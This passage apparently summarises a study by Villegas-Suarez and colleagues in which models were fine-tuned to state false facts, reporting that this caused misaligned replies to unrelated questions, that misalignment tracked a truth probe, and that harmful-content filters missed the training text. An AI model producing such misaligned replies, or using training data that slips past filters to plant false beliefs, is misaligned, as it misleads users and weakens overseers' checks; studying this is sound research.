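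Both sets of answers taught the model to state the false fact. But for 11 of the 12 facts, training on the answers from the coherent world led to fewer misaligned (harmful or otherwise concerning) replies to unrelated questions. Among models trained on the instructed answers, misalignment was higher when a truth probe still favoured the real event more strongly, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of questions. Filters for harmful content flagged almost none of the training text.

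Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the conflict between the model's output and what it still represents as true causes the misalignment. The correlations fit this explanation but come from only 12 facts. Something else in the text must matter too, because the two sets led to different amounts of misalignment even when the probe favoured the real event equally. The study didn't test locate-and-edit methods, but the surface compliance seen after RLEdit's edits is a similar mismatch, and the usual editing scores don't measure misalignment.
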